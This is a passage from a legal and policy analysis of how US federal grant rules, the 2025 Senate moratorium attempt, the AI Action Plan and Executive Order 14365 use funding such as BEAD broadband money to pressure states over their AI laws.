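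The funding notice should include the definition, threshold, data and size of the deduction so that a state could check its figure and correct it before scoring. The Administrative Procedure Act does not require agencies to seek public comments on grant criteria. Publishing a draft for comment would still be worthwhile, because the department's answers to objections would become part of the record that a court reviews.

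Officials' emails would need to be consistent with the department's stated reasons. If they showed that a political appointee had picked five states and asked for a threshold that would catch them, those states would have a strong case under *Department of Commerce*, however good the data were. If the stated reasons were the real ones, the department would also be in a good position against a Spending Clause challenge. States would know the test, the test would concern the railways being funded, and losing five points in one competition is far from coercion.

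The department might prefer to leave "burdensome" undefined and let reviewers use their judgment. *Finley* would help it against a claim that the word was too vague, and a court might accept the scores if the reviewers wrote careful, consistent reasons for each one. The scores would be harder to defend if two states with similar laws got different ones. Without a definition, the department would have to explain the difference from the reviewers' notes, and NIH's notes contained no such explanation.

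If burden means delay in approving a project, a state law that makes AI developers publish safety plans would not count against the state, because it would add no days to the approval of a railway bridge. The department could redefine burden as the cost of complying with the law, and might measure that cost accurately, but the cost would have no bearing on whether anyone could deliver the railway. The department would then need another statute that allowed it to consider the law at all. Statutory authority and the Spending Clause would matter even more for the broadband money in Trump's AI order, because NTIA's exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act also exempts it from review under *State Farm*.

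## White House rules on who decides grants, 2025 and 2026

A state that challenges a grant decision in court has to show how officials reached it. Its evidence is usually the funding notice, the scores and the reviewers' comments, which agencies produce partly to follow the Uniform Guidance, OMB's government-wide grant rules. In August 2025 Trump ordered political appointees to review grants before agencies award them. In that review, an appointee could count a state's laws against it without lowering its score. OMB proposed in May 2026 to make the review a binding regulation, but Congress has blocked the proposal until December 11, 2026.

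### What the Uniform Guidance requires

An agency running a grant competition must publish a funding notice and normally leave it open for at least 30 days. The notice must describe the criteria reviewers will use, their relative weights if some count for more than others, and any other factors officials may consider when choosing among applications, such as spreading the money across regions. An agency that wanted to take burdensome state laws into account would therefore name that criterion in the notice, as HUD, the Education Department and CMS all did.

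Agencies must also review the merit of each application to pick the recipients most likely to deliver the programme's results. They often ask outside experts to score the applications, but the official who makes the awards does not have to follow the experts' ranking.

The clause on agency priorities that OMB added in 2020 lets an agency terminate an award that "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities", as far as the law and the award's terms allow. The wording leaves it unclear whether an agency may end an award for not matching priorities it adopted after making the award. The agency must give the recipient its reasons in writing, though NIH's form letters gave little explanation.

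### The August 2025 order

Trump signed the executive order *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking* on August 7, 2025. He argued that the process had become so complicated that only organisations with extensive legal help could win grants, and that agencies were paying for "unfocused research of marginal social utility", according to Government Executive (2025). Federal employees who manage grants worried about added bureaucracy and political interference.

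Each agency head must name a senior political appointee to review funding notices and awards before the agency issues them. The appointee checks that each award fits the law, the agency's priorities and the national interest and, where applicable, advances the president's policy priorities. Experts can still score applications, but their views are only advisory. Trump told the appointees to use their own judgment instead of routinely deferring to the experts.

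A reasonable argument for letting a president's appointees decide grants is that voters can remove a president whose appointees spend the money badly, but have no say over a panel of outside experts. But a president's priorities can be anything the president announces. Trump listed things that agencies may not fund, including initiatives that "promote anti-American values", but did not list the priorities that awards must advance.

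He also said nothing in the order about state regulation. But four months later his AI order made light regulation of AI a federal policy, so an appointee could treat a state's AI law as relevant to the president's priorities. That would stretch the test, which concerns what the award would achieve, not what laws the applicant's state has passed.

Trump also told agencies to put a termination-for-convenience clause in their discretionary grants, so that they could immediately end an award that no longer served agency priorities or the national interest. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Grant Slam* (2025), read this as effectively conceding that most existing award terms did not allow such terminations. OMB has since described the change as clarifying authority that agencies already have. Crowell's reading is more natural, although an agency losing lawsuits might want clearer wording even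 if it thought the old wording was good enough.

### The 2026 proposed rule

On May 29, 2026, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and 41 other agencies proposed a rewrite of the Uniform Guidance in *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026). OMB currently labels the Uniform Guidance "guidance, not regulation", and most agencies gave it legal force by adopting it in their own regulations in 2014. The proposal would drop that label and rename it the Uniform Grants Regulation. After this first joint rule, OMB could amend the regulation through a single round of public comment, and the change would bind every grant-making agency on the same date. OMB notes that few agencies have issued separate rules for its amendments since 2014 anyway.

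OMB would also add the appointees' review to the section on merit review. Senior appointees would check whether the proposals an agency had selected for funding follow the principles in Trump's order, including that they advance his priorities. OMB would state that publishing a funding notice does not oblige an agency to make any awards.

Under these rules, regulatory burden could affect grant decisions without being a stated criterion. States could see from HUD's points and CMS's ratings how much a particular law counted, but an appointee applying "policy priorities" would not have to score the law or even mention it.

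OMB would also expand the risk review to let agencies consider whether an applicant had a history of "questionable practices", as long as they relied on public and verifiable information. OMB sensibly wants to keep money away from organisations with poor finances or doubtful integrity, but "questionable" is as vague as "burdensome", and an official who disliked a state's laws might try to use it.

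After making an award, an agency could add conditions to deal with listed risks. Adding a condition for any other reason would require the recipient's agreement. A state could therefore refuse a demand to stop enforcing its AI law, unless officials managed to present the law as one of those risks.

Refusing might not save the award, because the agency could suspend or terminate any discretionary award that it "otherwise determines is no longer in the Federal Government's interest". Every award would have to include the termination provisions, which would override an agency's own regulations unless a statute required those regulations. Recipients would lose the kind of protection that NIH's regulations gave its grantees.

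Some of the changes would help applicants. Agencies would have to announce all discretionary funding opportunities, including those they did not open to competition, and write the notices in plain language. An agency that allowed less than 30 days for applications would have to state in the notice that urgent circumstances required the shorter period. Applicants would not learn more about what happened in the appointee's review.

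OMB proposes no test for state AI laws in its sections on funding notices, merit review, risk or award conditions. In explaining its limits on how recipients may use grant money, it cites its own memoranda on discrimination and drones but none on state AI laws. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House had asked OMB to work with agencies to consider a state's AI rules in funding decisions. Unless OMB issues separate instructions, appointees in different agencies could reach opposite conclusions about the same law.

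### OMB's justification

OMB's main complaint is that the Biden administration attached many conditions to grants that had little to do with the grants' purpose, particularly conditions on diversity. It blames these conditions for waste and delay, and gives the example of BEAD, a programme that had not connected anyone to the internet in three years. OMB also cites a 2023 column in *The New York Times* by Ezra Klein, a liberal writer, who criticised the habit of making one project serve many unrelated goals.

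OMB relies mainly on two statutes for its authority. One lets its deputy director for management set "financial management policies and requirements" for the executive branch, and the other lets its director issue "supplementary interpretative guidelines" on the consistent use of grants. OMB adds that grants must serve purposes authorised by law, so agencies need not pay for anything else.

OMB also invokes the Spending Clause to defend the part of the rule that would bar recipients from using grant money for unlawful diversity practices, for promoting "gender ideology" or for the gender transition of anyone under 19. OMB argues that publishing these bans gives clear notice, that the bans keep money directed to the purpose of each grant, and that nobody has to apply. It also stresses that the bans cover only what recipients do under the award.

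This defence would not work for a condition on a state's AI law, because such a condition would concern what the state does outside the grant. OMB contrasts its bans with a hypothetical condition designed to make recipients do things unrelated to the programme's purposes. A state could quote that passage, and OMB's complaint about unrelated conditions in the Biden years, against any agency that required it to repeal an AI law to get a railway grant.

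States get less notice of priorities than of bans, because a state can read a list of forbidden activities before it signs but cannot read next year's priorities. OMB could argue that the termination clause is itself clear, since the state would know when it accepted the money that the agency could withdraw it. If a court agreed, the state would do better to argue that the statute behind the grant does not let the agency withdraw money because its priorities changed.

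### The states' objections

On July 13, the last day for comments, 22 state attorneys general (2026) and the governors of Kentucky and Pennsylvania asked OMB to withdraw the rule. OMB received almost half a million responses, according to Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026).

The states argue first that OMB has no power to issue so broad a rule. The statute on financial management comes from the Chief Financial Officers Act of 1990, which Congress passed because agencies had unreliable financial information and obsolete systems. The states think it lets OMB lead on such matters, but not write binding conditions on gender, immigration or scientific research for programmes that Congress gave to other agencies. They cite a 2025 decision in which a federal court in Massachusetts compared the Uniform Guidance to an "accounting manual".

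The history supports the states, but the statute uses the word "requirements", which suggests that OMB can do more than advise. OMB has also partly avoided the problem by having 41 agencies join the rule, so that each adopts it under its own powers. The attorneys general reply that those agencies adopted OMB's text with virtually no explanation of how it would affect their own programmes. This may be their best argument, because *State Farm* requires any agency that makes a rule to give reasons, and the statute for a given programme may leave no room for the president's priorities. They point to an attempt to cut New York's transit security money over its sanctuary policies, although Congress had required officials to award that money "solely on risk".

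The attorneys general, most of them Democrats, also object that recipients would have to follow "undefined political priorities" and could lose an award at any time, for any reason, even after doing everything they had promised. They argue that the uncertainty would lead states to divert money and staff from the programmes to protect themselves, even if no agency ended a grant. They add that a president with different politics could inherit the same power after the 2028 election.

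Their last main point is that Congress controls federal spending. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, a president who wants to cancel money that Congress has appropriated must ask Congress, and may not delay spending it because of a policy disagreement. An agency therefore could not reject every applicant and keep the money. The act is less useful to a single rejected state, because the agency can spend the full amount on other applicants.

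### Congress's freeze

Senate appropriators from both parties put a ban on the rule into a temporary spending bill in early August, according to Roll Call's *Senate's funding patch adds Trump requests but blocks grant rule* (2026). The Senate passed the bill 90 to 6, the House passed it 370 to 48, and Trump signed it on September 2, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026). Section 157 prohibits the government from issuing or finalising the rule, or a "substantially similar" one, through December 11, 2026.

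The rule therefore remains a proposal. Opponents threatened in July to sue, but courts have no final rule to review yet. In mid-November Congress had not decided whether to extend the ban, according to Federal News Network's *Congress needs to decide whether it'll continue to block the administration's planned* (2026). An undated appeal to scientists, *Urge Congress to Block the OMB Rule and Support Science*, warned that none of the proposed funding bills contained the ban. If the ban lapses, OMB can finalise the rule.

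The ban is also limited to rules that revise the Uniform Guidance. Trump's August 2025 order stays in force, and agencies can write similar terms into their own grant policies. Some are doing so, according to *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*, by the American Institute of Biological Sciences (AIBS). The National Science Foundation, however, reviewed thousands of comments and then removed from its draft policy the provisions that rested only on OMB's proposal. AIBS wants Congress to extend the ban to agencies' own actions.

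### One application under the old and new rules

Suppose a state's emergency agency applies for $10 million to install flood sensors. The state also has a law that requires developers of powerful AI models to publish safety plans. The funding notice offers 40 points for need, 40 for design and 20 for the budget, and does not mention state law. There is enough money for ten projects. Three reviewers score the application 95, 92 and 86, an average of 91, which ranks it fourth. The eleventh-ranked project has 84.

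Before August 2025, a reviewer who disliked the AI law could have acted on that opinion only by marking down the sensors. If the third reviewer had given 56 instead of 86, the state's average would have fallen to 81, and the project with 84 would have taken the state's place among the ten winners. But that score would have been 36 points below the next lowest, and the reviewer would have had to explain the gap in the comments in terms of need, design or budget. The official making the awards could also have passed over the state, but only because of a factor listed in the notice.

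Under Trump's order, the application can score 91, rank fourth and still lose. The appointee might decide that giving $10 million to a state with an "onerous" AI law does not advance the president's priorities, and fund the project ranked eleventh instead, without changing any score. The agency might tell the state only that its project was not selected. In describing the review it wants to make permanent, OMB does not mention any score or written finding that the appointee must produce, so the real reason might be recorded only in an email or not at all.

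The state might still obtain the ranking through a lawsuit or a public records request and see that the agency had skipped the state. That would suggest that something other than the reviewers' scores had decided the outcome, but it wouldn't show what. If agencies had also skipped other states with AI laws, a judge would have more evidence of the reason. The agency also takes a risk if it records no reasons, since a court can reject an unexplained decision.

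OMB's rule would also put the state's funding at risk after the award. Suppose the state wins the grant and spends $4 million of it, and its legislature then passes a stricter AI law. The agency asks the state to agree not to enforce the law as a new condition of the grant, and the state refuses, as the rule would normally allow. The agency then ends the award as no longer in the government's interest and withholds the remaining $6 million. This time the state would have a termination letter, but the letter would not mention the AI law if officials only repeated the wording of the clause. The state would probably have to sue for the $6 million in the Court of Federal Claims.

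## The 2025 Senate vote on state AI laws and the AI Action Plan

Seven months before Trump's December 2025 order on "onerous" AI laws, Republicans in Congress tried to pass a statute to stop states from enforcing AI laws. A statute would have removed the objection, raised by cities in 2020 and by states over the immigration conditions, that officials were adding demands Congress had never authorised.

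### From a ban to a grant condition

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of its budget bill. The Senate was considering the bill under reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority. The Senate's Byrd Rule bars reconciliation bills from including provisions that are mainly about policy rather than the budget. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on federal funding, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*.

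The version that Cruz's committee released on June 5 offered $500 million in new BEAD money for AI infrastructure to states that paused their AI laws, according to Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025). On June 27 the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the Byrd Rule, accepted the provision (Neenan, *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding*, 2025).

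### The last text and its exceptions

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, objected that the pause would undermine state laws protecting children online and consumers' privacy. On June 29 she and Cruz agreed on new wording that cut the pause from ten years to five, set out in the U.S. Senate's *Support for Artificial Intelligence Under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program*. During those five years, a state that took the new money could not enforce any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The last term could include ordinary statistical modelling that produces a score or recommendation to influence a human decision.

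A state could still enforce:

- laws whose main purpose and effect was to make AI easier to deploy, for example by streamlining permits;
- laws that put no substantive requirement on AI, such as a rule on design, documentation, liability or tax;
- requirements imposed under federal law;
- requirements imposed under "generally applicable" laws, such as those on deceptive business practices, child online safety, or the use of a person's name, image or voice, if those laws could address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden" while reasonably serving their broader purposes.

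Any fee or bond also had to reflect actual costs and treat AI like other systems that do comparable work.

The burden test therefore applied only to general laws. A law that covered only AI developers, such as one requiring them to publish safety plans, would have fallen under the pause even if compliance cost little, because it imposes a documentation requirement and is not generally applicable.

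Blackburn and Cruz did not define "undue" or "disproportionate" in their draft. A judge would probably decide whether a burden is undue by weighing it against what the law achieves, as HUD's 2004 definition of a housing barrier did. The judge would decide whether it is disproportionate by comparing the burden on AI companies with the burden on everyone else, so a law can be disproportionate even if its benefits justify its burden.

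Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects performers' voices from imitation, may be such a law. Blackburn wanted to preserve it, but Arnold and Bullock, in *The AI Moratorium* (2025), thought the new wording would probably not protect it, because the act's burden falls almost entirely on AI companies. They also argued that the comma before the phrase about burden made that phrase apply to every law on the list, not only the last.

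*The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, a commentary from the R Street Institute, a think tank that supported the pause, takes the opposite view. It treats the list as clarifying an existing exemption and predicts that states would stretch that exemption to regulate AI under other names. States could well have done so. But the earlier draft already exempted generally applicable laws without mentioning burden, so a court would probably have assumed that the added words about burden narrowed the exemption.

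### Who would have applied the burden test

State officials would have judged compliance first, since a state taking the money would have had to certify that it was complying with the pause. The Commerce Department could then have disagreed and taken money back. Because of NTIA's exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act, a state could not have used that act to demand a reasoned explanation of why its law was an undue burden.

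Judges would probably have applied the draft's wording too. It said that no state receiving the money "may enforce" a covered law, and the Supreme Court has let companies sue under similar wording in an airline statute. According to *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025), an AI company could have asked a federal court to declare a state law unenforceable, or waited for the state to sue and raised the pause as a defence. One judge might then have upheld a law that another judge, or the department, considered too burdensome.

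In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*, Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that states, school districts and parents would have to prove that a law was not an undue burden. She may have been right, but the draft did not assign the burden of proof, and a court could have put it on the company claiming the protection.

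Some of Cantwell's other examples are less convincing. She warned that the pause would block state laws on robocalls, some of them decades old, but a machine that dials a list of numbers doesn't obviously produce a score or recommendation that influences a human decision. Her warning about laws against rent-setting algorithms is stronger, because those programs do recommend a price.

### How much money was at risk

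Cruz's office said taking the new money was voluntary, and that only states that took it could lose any of their existing BEAD grants. Cantwell replied that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could make states accept it, because he had to approve their broadband plans before they could spend anything. She concluded that all $42.45 billion was at risk.

The last draft supports Cruz on the first point, since the department could recover money from a state that broke the pause only if the state had received some of the new funds. Cantwell was concerned about how Lutnick would use his power to approve plans, which the draft did little to limit.

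Even on Cruz's reading, accepting the money would have been a poor bargain for many states. Utah's original allotment was $317 million, according to Cantwell's *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*. The draft set aside $25 million of the new money to negotiate bulk discounts, leaving $475 million. If NTIA had divided that in the same proportions as the original money, Utah would have got about $3.5 million. If the state had taken it and the department later found that it had enforced a forbidden law, Utah could have lost the whole $317 million. A cautious governor would have declined, so the pause would have covered many states only if Lutnick had pressed them to accept.

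### The 99 to 1 vote

The compromise collapsed within about a day. Blackburn joined Cantwell in proposing to remove the whole provision, and early on July 1 the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against.

Blackburn said the agreed wording could still let large technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", and that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed federal protections (Hendrix, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*, 2025). Other Republicans thought their own states had valuable AI laws, or did not want to put popular internet grants at risk (Axios, *Senate strips AI moratorium*, 2025). Seventeen Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and legislators from all 50 states had also opposed the provision.

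Supporters argued that companies should not have to follow 50 sets of rules. Lutnick said a single national standard would end the "chaos" of differing state laws and help companies develop technology for the military and critical industries, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding*. The R Street commentary put the number of AI-related laws at more than 1,000, a figure that probably includes bills no state had passed. But the pause would have required states that took the money to stop enforcing many of their rules for five years, without creating a national standard to replace them.

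The margin exaggerates the opposition. Cruz himself urged senators to remove the provision after the deal failed, and he said the compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept supporting it, according to Sentinel Colorado. The senators also voted only on the ten-year version, not on the five-year pause or the words "undue or disproportionate burden".

### The AI Action Plan

On July 23, three weeks after the vote, the White House took up the idea of using grants to influence state AI laws without a new statute. Its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) asked OMB to work with agencies that run "AI-related discretionary funding programs". As far as the law allowed, the agencies were to "consider a state's AI regulatory climate" and limit funding if the state's rules "may hinder the effectiveness of that funding or award".

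Under the AI Action Plan, the federal government should not send AI money to states with "burdensome AI regulations that waste these funds", but should leave states free to enact "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation" (quoted in IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan*).

Opponents called the plan's approach to grants the ten-year moratorium under a different name, according to Route Fifty's *Trump’s AI Action Plan targets states with ‘burdensome’ regulations* (2025). The plan has a similar aim but is narrower, because it covers only AI-related grants and does not stop states from enforcing their laws. It is also vaguer, because Blackburn and Cruz listed the kinds of law that were safe and the plan does not.

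The plan's four main phrases use different meanings of burden, and an agency could measure only some of them:

| Phrase in the plan | Closest meaning of burden | What an agency could measure |
|---|---|---|
| "burdensome AI regulations that waste these funds" | Compliance cost, if the grant pays it | Grant money spent on obeying a state AI law |
| "AI regulatory climate" | Conflict with federal policy | The number of AI laws, which does not show their effect on a project |
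| "may hinder the effectiveness" of an award | Interference with the funded project | Delays, extra costs or abandoned work caused by a particular law |
| "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation" | Compliance cost weighed against benefits, or agreement with federal policy | Costs to firms, though not whether a law is prudent |

The third phrase is the most useful to agencies. Suppose a hospital wins a $2 million federal grant to test an AI tool that reads chest scans, and a state law requires an assessment of the tool that costs $60,000, or 3 per cent of the grant, and takes two months. If a federal ethics review takes three months and can run at the same time, the law adds no delay. An agency could collect these figures by asking each applicant which state AI laws apply to its project and how much money and time they require. A state law on safety plans for the most capable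 models would cost the hospital nothing, because the hospital doesn't develop such models.

The word "may" weakens this test because an official could limit a grant based on a prediction, without finding that any project had suffered. The word "climate" weakens it further because it encourages officials to judge a state's laws as a whole, including laws unrelated to the grant.

### Complaints and the case for the plan

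Lawyers at Wilson Sonsini, a firm that advises many technology companies, noted that the plan neither distinguished "burdensome" from "prudent" rules nor specified which funds agencies could withhold, according to CFO Dive. Grace Gedye, a policy analyst at Consumer Reports, made the same complaint in Engadget's *Everyone's a loser in Trump's AI Action Plan*, and said the uncertainty left state legislators and governors "in a tight spot". They could not work out the consequences of a bill without knowing which grants counted as AI-related and how an agency would judge the law.

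Supporters saw the plan's funding instruction as a remedy for conflicting state rules. In *A Win for Innovation*, the advocacy group Alliance for the Future welcomed the instruction and called regulatory fragmentation one of the biggest threats to American leadership in AI. If a federal grant pays for the same AI system in several states, and each state requires a different test, some of the money goes to duplicated work. That is a fair reason for an agency to consider state law, and the agency could estimate the cost.

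The argument is much weaker for a project in a single state, which has only one set of state rules to follow. That state's law may still be expensive to follow, but not because of fragmentation. *The AI Action Plan*, an analysis by the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, describes the funding proposal as part of an effort to press states not to pass their own AI laws. If that was the main purpose, agencies had little reason to measure waste in individual projects.

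### Funding notices since the plan

Before the plan, agencies rarely used funding notices to regulate AI. *One Bad NOFO?* (2025) examined about 40,000 notices of funding opportunity (NOFOs) from 2009 to 2024 and, among those that mentioned AI, found only a handful of judging criteria or restrictions specific to it.

No known funding notice since July 2025 includes a score for a state's AI laws or a question to applicants about them. Agencies publish thousands of notices a year, so one may exist. But there is no such test in two National Science Foundation (NSF) notices that were among the most likely to include one, because both fund AI work and allow only one award per state or region.

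In March 2026 NSF announced up to 56 grants, one for each state, territory and the District of Columbia, to help people and businesses use AI. Each is worth $1 million a year for three years. In *TechAccess* (2026), NSF cites the Action Plan and promises to "dismantle barriers that slow AI adoption". Applicants must describe their state's existing AI planning but need not describe its laws. Reviewers consider factors such as the applicant's partners, milestones and plans for raising more money.

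The second notice, from July 2026, offers about $100 million for regional groups that give scientists access to computing power. The published criteria in NSF's *U.S. National Science Foundation State and Regional Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Hubs* (2026) cover governance, training, partnerships and the adequacy of the equipment, but not state laws.

The foundation did not turn the plan's passage on state AI laws into a criterion, but it did include parts of Trump's August 2025 order on grants in this second notice. Under the notice, it may favour institutions with lower overhead rates when proposals are otherwise equal, and may add terms that let it end awards for convenience.

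An applicant in a state with strict AI laws could therefore compete on the same published terms as anyone else but still lose in the appointees' review that Trump's grant order requires.

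## The "onerous" AI laws order and $21 billion of broadband money

Trump signed Executive Order 14365, on "onerous" state AI laws, less than five months after the White House published the AI Action Plan. The order uses BEAD, the programme Cruz had tried to use in the Senate. Cruz's pause would have bound only states that accepted new money, whereas the order threatens money that Congress had already told NTIA to divide among the states. The order's legality therefore depends mainly on how Congress designed BEAD.

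### How BEAD came to have $21 billion left

Congress based each state's share on how many of the country's poorly connected homes and businesses it has, with an adjustment for places where building is expensive. The shares ranged from $27.1 million for the US Virgin Islands to $3.3 billion for Texas, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) Program* (2025). To spend its share, a state needed NTIA to approve two plans. The initial proposal covered matters such as which locations were eligible, and its approval released at least 20 per cent of the state's share. The final proposal set out in detail how the state would pay for construction.

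Congress allowed six uses for the money, including building networks to homes and businesses. *The AI Preemption Executive Order's BEAD Strategy Faces Steep Legal Hurdles* (McGrail, 2026) lists the other five: connecting institutions that serve the community, collecting data and mapping, wiring apartment buildings, helping people get online and afford devices, and "any use determined necessary" by NTIA's head to advance the programme's goals. By the end of 2024 NTIA had approved every state's initial proposal, and many states had set aside large sums for mapping, digital literacy courses and devices. That December NTIA announced that it had obligated, or legally committed, all $42.45 billion to the states, and by mid-January 2025 it had approved the final proposals of Louisiana, Delaware and Nevada.

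The Trump administration then restarted the last stage. NTIA's *BEAD Restructuring Policy Notice* (June 2025) promised taxpayers "the greatest value for their broadband investment". It ended the preference for fibre-optic cable so that satellite and wireless companies could compete on price. It also dropped seven requirements, including those on labour and climate, told states to remove locations that did not need BEAD money, and gave them 90 days to choose builders again and submit new final proposals. It cancelled the three final approvals and NTIA's approval of everything other than construction.

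BEAD was due to reach about 3.79 million locations for about $18.2 billion as of early September 2026, or roughly $4,800 each. The administration describes the $21 billion left over as savings. Much of it probably is, since a satellite dish costs far less to install than miles of cable. But spending also fell because the list of locations was shorter and plans for training and devices were cancelled. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee that oversees NTIA, said the changes had raised costs for customers and that providers were surrendering their awards. Roth replied that changes had affected about 1 per cent of locations.

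### What Trump ordered

Section 4 of the order gave Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick 90 days to publish an evaluation of existing state AI laws. He had to consult four White House officials, including the president's lawyer and David Sacks, the special adviser for AI and crypto. The order did not require him to consult the states or ask for public comments.

The evaluation must identify onerous state laws that conflict with Trump's AI policy, including, at a minimum, laws in two categories he set. One category covers laws that require AI models to "alter their truthful outputs". His only example was a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which he said might force models to give false results to avoid treating groups differently. Bullock thinks the Colorado law is bad but doubts this reading. The law forbids only discrimination that is already unlawful, and it requires companies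 to take reasonable care and keep extensive records. Nothing in it appears to require a false answer. If Bullock is right, an official who applied the category strictly might find that few laws fit it.

The other category covers laws that "may compel" AI companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, which protects free speech, or another part of the Constitution. Because of the word "may", Lutnick could list a law before any court had found a violation. State AI safety laws could fall into this category because they mostly require disclosure. Lutnick could also list any law outside the two categories that he considered onerous and in conflict with the policy. Neither category is based on cost, although Trump's opening complaint was about the cost of complying with 50 sets of rules.

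Section 5(a) gave NTIA the same 90 days to issue a policy notice making states with listed laws ineligible for non-deployment funds. The list and the notice were both due on March 11, 2026, so a state could have learned on the same day that it was on the list and that it had lost the money. The order included no appeal, no way for a state to get off the list by repealing its law, and no way for a listed state to keep its broadband money by promising not to enforce the law.

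He did suggest such a promise for other grants. Section 5(b) requires every agency to determine whether it may attach conditions on state AI laws to its discretionary grants. It applies to more laws than section 5(a) because it covers any that conflict with Trump's policy, including laws the Justice Department has challenged in court. A lawsuit could therefore put a state's other grants at risk before a judge had ruled on the law. But agencies need only determine whether they may impose the conditions, and some could conclude that their statutes do not allow it. Bullock points out that Trump set no deadline for this review.

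Bullock also compared the final order with a draft that leaked in November 2025 and found them nearly identical in substance. The draft criticised California's SB 53 by name, along with Colorado's law. It dismissed catastrophic risk from AI as a "purely speculative suspicion" and blamed such laws on companies trying to use fear to shape regulation in their favour. The final order still criticises the Colorado law but leaves out SB 53, catastrophic risk and the accusation against companies. Bullock concluded that the administration was still likely to target SB 53, but no longer virtually certain to do so.

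The draft did not mention child safety, but in the final version Trump told his advisers not to propose that Congress override state laws protecting children from AI. That exception applies only to the proposal for Congress, so Lutnick could still list a child safety law and NTIA could still withhold money over it. Supporters of the order expect officials to leave such laws alone, which seems likely because the laws are popular in both parties. The category's limits are unclear, however, and a state could try to protect an unrelated AI law by presenting it as a child safety measure.

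### A list that has not appeared

On January 9, within its deadline, the Justice Department created its task force to challenge state AI laws. The Commerce Department moved more slowly. NTIA held a public session on the leftover money on February 11, and neither of its two questions for speakers mentioned state AI laws. At a Senate hearing that month, Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, asked whether the administration might retroactively make BEAD money depend on states not passing AI laws. Lutnick deferred his answer, according to the Free State Foundation (2026), a free-market think tank. He told senators that the department would spend the $21 billion in accordance with the law, according to an NTIA newsletter.

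March 11 passed without the list, but several websites reported that it had come out that day. AI Law Wiki's *News Commerce Dept State AI Laws Assessment 2026* names laws on it, including Colorado's act and SB 53. Intelligibberish's *AI Regulation Tracker* (2026) reported on March 19 that the department had released its evaluation. A state legislator searching for the list could easily find these pages and believe them.

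They are almost certainly wrong. In April the department did not answer Axios's question about the missed deadline, and a White House official promised more progress in the weeks and months ahead. On June 22 Andy Jung, a lawyer at the technology policy group TechFreedom, wrote for the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026) that the department had published neither the evaluation nor the policy notice. Jung supports a single federal standard, so he had no obvious reason to overlook an evaluation that served that aim.

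The official evidence also suggests that the list did not come out in March. Roth, who is responsible for the policy notice, told the House subcommittee on June 30 that she would not prejudge the outcome "before we've completed our review". According to Roll Call, she added that "the report will comply with the law", which suggests that it had not yet been published. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) also had 90 days from the list's publication to start considering a federal disclosure standard for AI. If the list had come out on March 11, the FCC would have had to act by June 9, but Jung found it still waiting almost two weeks later. The websites probably mistook the list's due date for its publication date.

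The department has not explained the delay. Axios noted that agencies had little time to write novel policies that could survive in court. Jung thought the administration had shifted its attention to Congress. In March, the administration asked Congress to override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens", a phrase that also needs a definition. Both explanations could be true, and Lutnick may also have wanted to avoid a fight with Republican senators who wanted the broadband money for their own states.

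The administration could act against a state without the list. In April the Justice Department joined a lawsuit that Elon Musk's company xAI had brought against Colorado's law, and Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement the same day. Section 5(b) also covers laws that the task force has challenged, so agencies could have begun weighing Colorado's law in their grant programmes without waiting for Lutnick's list.

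### The September notice

Roth had promised guidance on the leftover money "this summer", and on September 3, 2026, NTIA published a policy notice. It offered states another construction round for newly identified places without service, such as homes that other federal or state programmes had failed to reach. NTIA left everything else to "subsequent guidance", according to Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026). A spokesperson told Broadband Breakfast that the notice was the guidance Roth had meant. But the June hearing had concerned non-deployment funds, and the notice did not tell states how they could use those funds.

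NTIA wants to know what the new round will cost before it deals with the other uses. Correcting the lists of eligible places could take up to 97 days, bidding another 90, and NTIA's review 90 more. If each stage takes its full time, bidding will end by early March 2027 and NTIA's review in early June. Several states had not received their starting lists when the notice came out, so these dates may be later.

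This order of work is sensible because Congress created BEAD mainly to connect people, and a state that spent its leftover money on training could run short when it found more homes without service. The cost is also very uncertain. Michael Santorelli of New York Law School estimated that up to a million locations might qualify, at a cost of $5.6 billion to $9.3 billion. NTIA's tentative count was about 477,000. Santorelli's figures would leave $11.7 billion to $15.4 billion for other uses, and NTIA's count would probably leave more.

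NTIA could have published the rules for other uses without knowing the final sum, though, because a state doesn't need an exact budget to learn whether digital literacy courses are eligible or whether an AI law will disqualify it. Keith reported on September 30 that six senators, including the Republicans Susan Collins of Maine and Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, signed the letter pressing for that guidance. The Commerce Department does not appear to have released the guidance or the list of onerous laws in October or November.

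The new round also changes what the AI order puts at risk. Trump barred listed states from "non-deployment funds", which he did not define but which ordinarily means money for purposes other than building networks. If NTIA uses the term that way, a listed state could still get money for the new construction. But Trump also told NTIA to set conditions for all the "remaining funding", so the agency might try to extend the bar to construction money.

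### Can NTIA refuse money over an AI law?

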